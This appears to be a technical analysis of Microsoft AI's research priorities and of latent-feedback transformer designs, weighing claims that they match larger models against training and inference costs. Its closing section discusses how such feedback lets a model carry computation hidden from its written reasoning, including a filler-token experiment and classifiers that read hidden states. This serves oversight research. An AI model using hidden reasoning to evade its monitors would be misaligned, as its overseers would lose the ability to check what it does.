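After pretraining, the team used reinforcement learning to teach MAI-Thinking-1 to reason, starting from a model that had not been trained on any examples of reasoning. The model learns little from problems it nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so the team filters them out. The model first makes 16 attempts at each problem. If between 5% and 80% succeed, it makes more, for a total of 128, and the team trains on the problem if 10% to 80% of those succeed.

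The training method, which comes from DeepSeek, compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts are correct and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

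Long training runs often fail because the model becomes too repetitive or too random. Microsoft AI added a control that measures how varied the model's choices are. When variety drops too low, the control relaxes a limit on how quickly unlikely tokens can become more probable, and when variety is high enough, it tightens the limit. This worked better than rewarding variety. The team also capped some extreme adjustments that had been causing runs to fail. It trained separate specialist models in science, in programming, and in helpfulness and safety, then combined them into one model.

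Nobody could have been sure that these changes to a training method would work. They reasonably count as exploratory research, though they are modest compared with redesigning the transformer.

Leaders in the division clearly valued this work. The keynote in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) described reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces where agents practice, as the "really big thing" of the past year. The division now offers a service that trains its models on customers' own workflows, and Suleyman called customers' records of real work the most valuable data when he announced it. AI Frontiers had built similar environments for Fara1.5, so its agent researchers could offer something the division already wanted.

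### How well Langford's description fits

The division's descriptions of its work partly support Langford. It called its approach to pretraining "scaling-focused" and wrote that it favors "simple, scalable recipes". The Stack described the division's "hill climbing" as a series of incremental optimizations. Suleyman's 2025 hiring list for the Superintelligence team had no separate group for new designs. People hired for pretraining do work on designs, but usually for the next model.

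The technical report also covers a narrow range of designs, and its chapter on pretraining describes very little research into different kinds of model. The team varied the number and position of the experts, how attention covers earlier text, and how training begins. It did not report trying a model that feeds its final hidden state back in, or one that learns to predict something other than text during pretraining.

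But the lack of bolder designs is fairly weak evidence. A technical report covers the choices that led to a finished model, and a company has little reason to describe every idea that failed. It may also keep its most promising ideas secret. Microsoft AI could have tested several radical designs and dropped them, or it could be testing one now.

The report also describes work up to June 2026, while Langford saw the division in the autumn, and its leaders may have become less open to new ideas by then. The timing of MAI-Base-2 may also explain part of his experience. If the 38-day run had just finished when Microsoft AI (2026) announced the model on October 15, it began in about the first week of September, just as AI Frontiers arrived. The team had already settled the design and committed 16,000 chips by then, so the newcomers could not have influenced that model.

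The schedule is a weaker explanation for why Langford says he could not get serious consideration for ideas that might have gone into the next model, because the training run had ended about three weeks before he published his post.

Microsoft AI probably did a good deal of research, but mostly on methods that would improve the next large model and quickly show a lower loss. A new way of training hidden states would have needed someone senior to waive the usual test or fund a larger experiment that measured planning directly, and Langford evidently found no one who would do either.

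## Can a better design be worth as much as a bigger model?

In his farewell post, Langford cited ByteDance's work on a close relative of the full-bandwidth transformer as a sign that such a design could perhaps match a model "twice the size". He then asked what halving the cost of training and running models would be worth in an industry with investments "approaching a trillion dollars".

The design improves small models and adds very little to the cost of generating text. But it makes training more expensive, and in the most careful test so far, the variant was worth about 14% more parameters, not 100%.

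### How the feedback works

An ordinary transformer returns only the chosen token to its first layer because this makes training fast. During training the whole text is already available, so the software can process every token at once, as long as each layer uses only the results of lower layers at earlier tokens. In the ferry sentence, layer 10 at "of" can use what layer 9 computed at "ferry", but not what layer 24 computed there.

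This restriction brings no benefit when the model generates text, because the model has to finish one token before starting the next anyway. When it starts a token, it has already computed the top layer's result for the previous one. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) describes a way to use that result. Wang and Cai did the work as interns at AI Frontiers, and Langford was the last of the eight listed authors.

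Their model combines the last hidden state with the chosen token:

next input = (W₁ × last hidden state) ⊙ σ(W₂ × token).

Here "token" means the list of numbers that represents the token, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the hidden state becomes (2, −1) after the first multiplication and the token becomes (2.2, −2.2) after the second. σ turns the token's numbers into 0.9 and 0.1, so the first layer receives (1.8, −0.1). The token therefore controls how much of each part of the hidden state reaches the first layer.

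Wang and colleagues gave the token this smaller role because they feared a model that simply added the two would learn to ignore the hidden state. They found no sign of this in a small test, so the simpler method may work as well. With either method, the model still writes ordinary text one token at a time.

### Training in several passes

Feedback makes training harder. The input at "late" depends on the final hidden state at "is", which depends on the one at "ferry", and so on back to the start. Calculating these states exactly would mean processing the text one token at a time.

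Wang and colleagues instead process the whole text several times. The first pass is ordinary. In each later pass, every token receives the hidden state that the previous pass computed for the token before it. With three passes, the hidden state at "ferry" can affect the inputs at "is" and "late". The training loss is the first pass's loss plus the average loss of the later passes.

A generated answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and hundreds of passes would take far too much computation. Three passes were about enough, because further passes barely changed the hidden states. The researchers don't know exactly why. One of their guesses is that each pass changes only part of the input, since the token stays the same.

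They also saved computing power by using ordinary training for the first 75% of each long run. In one run of 200 billion tokens, they used two passes for the remaining 25%. The model worked well with two passes but became unstable when they repeated the feedback many more times, as happens in a long answer. Giving 3% of the batches a third pass fixed this. The loss then stayed flat through 30 passes, and in a longer test they found no breakdown after 1,000.

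The fix took surprisingly little compute, but it didn't always work. With the same schedule, a run of 400 billion tokens became unstable again, and the researchers had to use either three passes for the whole final quarter or four passes at the end. A company planning a run of 30 trillion tokens might discover such a problem very late, but it could return to the model it saved before the feedback began and try a different schedule.

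### What the billion-parameter models could do

Wang and colleagues compared their models with standard transformers trained on up to a trillion tokens. The table shows scores after instruction tuning, for the 400-billion-token run that used three passes in its final quarter. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, extra pass over the prompt | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
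|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

The three middle columns are the best evidence that the feedback itself helps, because all three use the same model with the same parameters. With feedback off, the model scored about as well as a standard model trained on the same number of tokens, and turning feedback on improved every score.

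Before instruction tuning, feedback did not consistently help on MATH-500, particularly in the larger runs, although it generally helped on the other three tests. The problem disappeared after tuning, during which the researchers always used three passes.

The paper's overall comparison is with standard models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, but the results vary widely between tests. A standard model's MATH-500 score rose by only one point when its training text grew from 400 billion tokens to a trillion. When extra text helps this little, even a small gain from a new design looks equivalent to a huge amount of extra text. The full-bandwidth model beat the trillion-token model on MATH-500 by 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500.

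### What training costs

The cost of a run depends on the average number of passes. For the schedule with 3% of three-pass batches, that is

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28,

so training on 400 billion tokens takes as much computing power as ordinary training on 512 billion. For the more stable schedule, the average is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5,

which is equivalent to 600 billion.

A standard model trained on 1.5 times as many tokens would also use 600 billion. The schedule that needs less computing power therefore saves about 15% of it if it matches that model, and the stable one saves nothing. The stable schedule would also take slightly longer than that model to train. A training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass and 1.13 seconds with three, so the run would take about 1.53 times as long as ordinary training on the same text, rather than 1.5 times.

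The design saves 200 billion tokens of text, which is valuable to a company running out of good material. When Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1, it had more web text than it needed but used its best mathematics text more than once, so the saving would matter more for mathematics than for general web text.

An outside test found a smaller benefit. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), who developed a rival design called Attention Latent Feedback, trained mixture-of-experts models with and without the New York group's method. A standard model needed 1.18 times as many tokens to match the full-bandwidth one, whose schedule cost 1.25 times as much per token. Microsoft AI's efficiency test would therefore give

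1.18 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 0.94,

which is a narrow failure. Xiong and colleagues had an interest in making their own design look better, but they did use the version of the full-bandwidth recipe that gave the lower loss in their tests.

### What running the model costs

Microsoft AI's test counts only training, so it leaves out the design's main advantage, which comes when the model generates text. Feedback adds only two matrix multiplications per token. On a single Nvidia H100 chip handling one request at a time, it reduced speed from 214 tokens per second to 209, or 2.3%. If feedback lets a company serve a smaller model, the company saves money on every answer.

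The model can process the prompt once, as usual, and start using feedback when it begins to answer. An extra pass over the prompt doubles that part of the work. For a 200-token question with a 1,000-token answer, the total rises from 1,200 tokens processed to 1,400, or 17%. For an agent that takes in 20,000 tokens of web pages before writing 500, it nearly doubles, from 20,500 to 40,500. (Each prompt token takes less time than a generated one, because the model processes the prompt in parallel.) The extra pass raised the GSM8K score by more than two points but didn't improve the MATH-500 score, so it would often not be worth the added computation for agents.

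Wang and colleagues also consider the current version of their design incompatible with multi-token prediction, which speeds up generation by drafting several tokens at once, because the feedback needs each token's hidden state before the model can process the next token. Multi-token prediction made text generation about 1.7 times faster in the Next-Latent Prediction experiments, and losing that speedup could easily outweigh the feedback's savings. Wang and colleagues suggest adding Next-Latent Prediction, whose small network could draft the missing hidden states, but they have not tested this.

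### The evidence for "twice the size"

Langford's figure comes from *Recycler* (2026), a paper by the Seed research team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Recycler passes the previous hidden state through a small adapter and feeds the result into the next step along with the token.

The ByteDance team started from the observation that, in multi-token prediction, an add-on network with about 2% as many parameters as the main model predicted text about as well as a separate model with a quarter as many. The add-on received the hidden state as well as the token, so the hidden state must have contained a lot of useful information.

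According to the paper's abstract, Recycler outperformed models with two to three times as many parameters and did particularly well in reasoning and mathematics. Langford's "twice the size" is the low end of ByteDance's range. But the abstract does not give the sizes of the models, the amount of training text or the cost of the extra passes, all of which matter to a claim about money.

In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) tested the same basic idea of adding the hidden state to the token. They trained models with 60 million to 778 million parameters, tuned the standard and feedback versions separately, and compared them at equal computing power. They also varied the amount of text and the number of passes through it.

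With the model's size fixed, feedback saved up to 48% of the computing power. It saved the most when the models had 400 different tokens of text per parameter and a budget equal to two ordinary passes through the text. At 12.5 tokens per parameter, feedback used 8% more computing power than ordinary training. Large companies' training is usually much closer to the first case. MAI-Base-1 trained on about 860 tokens per active parameter, though some were repeats.

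These savings depend on keeping the model small. A small model that has already seen a great deal of text improves very slowly, so a standard one needs much more training to match the feedback version. A company could instead make the standard model larger. Huang and colleagues found that feedback helped about as much as giving the model 1.14 times as many parameters, but made training cost 1.20 to 1.27 times as much. In every case they fitted, a larger standard model with the same training cost would have had a loss 0.006 to 0.012 lower than the feedback model's.

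The bigger model is the better buy if only training costs count. But it also costs more each time someone uses it, so a company with many users could recover the feedback model's extra training cost because that model is cheaper to run.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The large gap between 1.14 and Langford's figure could be partly due to what the researchers measured. Huang and colleagues based their figure on loss, while ByteDance reported its biggest gains in reasoning and mathematics. Loss can be a poor guide to this kind of design. In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) compared eight ways of training a related design, and the model with the lowest loss solved problems no better than a standard model. They had measured loss over only a few passes, whereas generating an answer has the same effect as running a great many.

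The size of the model also matters. In the three sizes that Xiong and colleagues tested, their own design lowered the loss by 0.024, 0.023 and 0.022. Under the rounded scaling law from the previous section, lowering the loss by 0.023 would take about 22% more parameters in a model with one billion. It would take 100% more in a model with 30 billion, because adding parameters helps less as models grow. If the gain from feedback stays roughly constant as models grow, Langford's estimate could be right for large models even though it is much too high for small ones.

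The law that Huang and colleagues fitted to their own results predicts otherwise. For 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, it gives

1.14 × (1,000 ÷ 300)^0.010 × 300^0.007 ≈ 1.20,

or 20% more parameters. (The formula counts parameters in units of 100 million and tokens in units of 10 billion.) It accurately predicted the results for their 778-million-parameter model, which they had left out of the fit. But a 30-billion-parameter model is nearly 40 times larger still, so neither calculation should carry much weight.

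### Rival designs

Several groups tried to pass more information between tokens in 2026, but they disagreed about where it should come from. As Xiong and colleagues describe them, the Latent Recurrent Transformer gives every layer at the next token access to the result of one chosen layer. Recirculation takes a trained model and adds a link that sends a later layer's result to an earlier layer. In Attention Latent Feedback, each layer can draw on results from the same layer and every layer above it, and the model learns how much weight to give each one.

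The top layer may have been a slightly poor source for the New York group's feedback. Xiong and colleagues tried feeding back one layer at a time and got the lowest loss from a layer just below the top. Cai and colleagues let their model learn which layers to use, and it relied mostly on the middle ones. This is probably because the top layer specializes in choosing the next token, which the model already receives as input. The best layer's loss was only about 0.004 lower than the top layer's, but switching would add no overhead.

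Cai and colleagues' design, the temporal residual, may be the easiest for a company to adopt because engineers can add it to a finished model. It carries a second list of numbers from each token to the next, which every layer can read and update. The model begins by ignoring this list, so at first it behaves exactly as it did before. The researchers added the design to a 4.2-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it on five billion tokens. If every token cost 2.9 times as much as usual, which was their figure for the later stage of training, this took about

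2.9 × 6 × (4.2 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations,

less than a sixth of the cost of ordinary training for a billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens.

They tried to add the full-bandwidth transformer to a finished model in the same way and failed, probably because it needs far more training. Ziyang Cai had been one of the two interns on the full-bandwidth paper, so they probably didn't fail because they were unfamiliar with the design. Recycler reduced loss only 20% as much as the temporal residual did, though its developers designed it mainly for pretraining.

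| Design | Largest model | Main result | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 1 billion parameters | Matched about 1.5 times the tokens | 28% to 50% more training; generation 2% slower |
| Attention Latent Feedback | 4 billion, 162 million active | Matched 1.38 times the tokens at 1.6 billion parameters | 25% more training; 1.1% more arithmetic in generation |
| Temporal residual | 4.2 billion parameters | 5 to 13 points better on competition mathematics | 2.9 times the cost per token of fine-tuning; generation 14% to 34% slower |

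Attention Latent Feedback has an efficiency gain of 1.10 (1.38 divided by its training cost of 1.25), so it would pass a test that the full-bandwidth transformer narrowly failed. But Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a larger standard model does about as well for the same training cost.

Other rival designs are harder to judge. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a model that feeds back a weighted average of the possible next tokens instead of a hidden state. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang (2026) proposes a more radical redesign but acknowledges that its gains in reasoning and efficiency "remain to be established".

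All these models are small compared with commercial ones, but Tencent has tested a different design at full scale. WeChat AI, a research group at the company, gave models with 80 billion and 617 billion parameters extra hidden computation for each token, and both improved on standard models in controlled comparisons. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (Liu, 2026) presents the method as a way to keep improving a strong model without making it larger. Because of the extra computation, the results don't support Langford's claim about halving costs, but they do show that a company can make an unusual design work on a very large model.

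Reinforcement learning could still be an obstacle to adopting feedback. Cai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked only if they saved the hidden states from each attempt and reused them in training. When they used an approximation, accuracy fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps. Reusing saved states is exact only if the attempts come from the current version of the model, but large training systems often learn from slightly older attempts. This would matter a good deal to Microsoft AI, which relied on reinforcement learning to teach MAI-Thinking-1 to reason.

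### What would the saving be worth?

Even if Langford is right about "twice the size", training costs would not halve. The table compares a feedback model with the larger standard model it matches when both are trained on the same text. It assumes that costs are proportional to the number of parameters, that feedback adds 25% to training costs, and that generation takes 2.4% longer per token, as in the H100 test.

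| Cost | If it matches a model twice its size | If it matches a model 1.14 times its size |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 38% lower | 10% higher |
| Generating text | 49% lower | 10% lower |
| Reading the prompt once | 50% lower | 12% lower |
| Reading the prompt twice | About the same | 75% higher |

Langford's estimate holds for generating text and for reading the prompt once. If the less favorable figure is right, the company pays more for training and saves a modest amount each time someone uses the model. A trillion dollars of investment also pays for research staff, buildings and other things that a smaller model would not make cheaper.

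Still, his broader point would hold even if the saving were much smaller than half. One percent of a trillion dollars is $10 billion, enough to fund a 50-person lab for 200 years if it cost $50 million a year. Microsoft would get only part of such a saving, and most research ideas save nothing, but the research can be worthwhile even if its odds of success are quite poor.

The historical record also suggests that research is worthwhile. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to 14 months. At that rate, halving the computing power needed for training would equal eight months of ordinary progress in algorithms, and a 1.10-fold efficiency gain would equal about one month. They also estimated that growth in computing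 power had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the efficiency gain came from changes that help more at larger scale, mainly the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer. If they are right, a company that tests ideas only on small models could miss the most valuable ones. It should also expect most new designs to contribute very little.

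ByteDance pays for both scaling and exploratory research. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports a talk in which Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance's Seed team said the company was concentrating its resources on scaling and had chosen not to invest in other developers of general-purpose models. ByteDance was considering $70 billion in capital spending for 2026. In early 2025 it had also set up a group called Seed Edge for long-term exploration, which it exempted from performance reviews. ByteDance evidently doesn't think it has to choose between the two, and its example is better support for Langford's case against relying on scaling alone than the "twice the size" figure is.

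### Reasoning that people cannot read

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that latent feedback has a safety drawback. Developers often check what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works partly because an ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of computation between written tokens. A 24-layer model like the New York group's can run at most 24 layers in a row before it has to write out an intermediate result. With feedback, the computation can continue from token to token without appearing in the text, so over 100 tokens it could run through 2,400 layers.

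Cai and colleagues showed that a feedback model can learn to use the information it carries forward. They trained one on worked solutions in which meaningless filler tokens replaced part of the reasoning, then tested it on GSM8K problems. It got 21% right when it answered immediately and 40% when it first produced a thousand filler tokens, which were all that a reader of the transcript would have seen before the answer. A standard model trained in the same way gained nothing from the filler, and the feedback model's advantage disappeared when the researchers erased the information it was carrying forward.

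The researchers trained the model to do this, and feedback may hide much less in ordinary use. Before instruction tuning, the New York group's model wrote a median of 467 tokens on MATH-500 problems with feedback and 486 without, so it still wrote out nearly as much reasoning as usual. But the length does not show whether the model left out something important.

A monitor could try to read the hidden states directly. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this on short texts, some of which set a value to 0 or 1 and then added irrelevant steps. With feedback, the classifier recovered the value from the input to the first layer every time. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for, and a plan to mislead a user would be much harder to find.

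Earlier work on a related kind of model was less encouraging. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* introduced a model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing each token. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tried to interpret the model's hidden states and found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning. But the results depended heavily on the method and the layers examined, so it is hard to know whether the reasoning was absent or the methods missed it.

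Companies may adopt hidden reasoning anyway. Zhu expects models to do more of their thinking in hidden states and their written reasoning to become less readable. He gave this as a reason not to train on other companies' outputs, since the reasoning competitors can collect would become less useful. A company that wants to stop competitors from copying its models could see that as an advantage.

The flight recorder that Langford proposed could record hidden reasoning using little storage. At two bytes per number, the New York group's hidden states would take up about three kilobytes per token, or three gigabytes for a million tokens. Investigators might not need to store the hidden states at all. On four sample answers, Wang and colleagues reconstructed the model's internal record from the text alone in three passes, and the model's choice of next token then matched the original 99.88% of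 the time. An investigator with access to the model could therefore recover most of what it had computed, but would still have to interpret the numbers.
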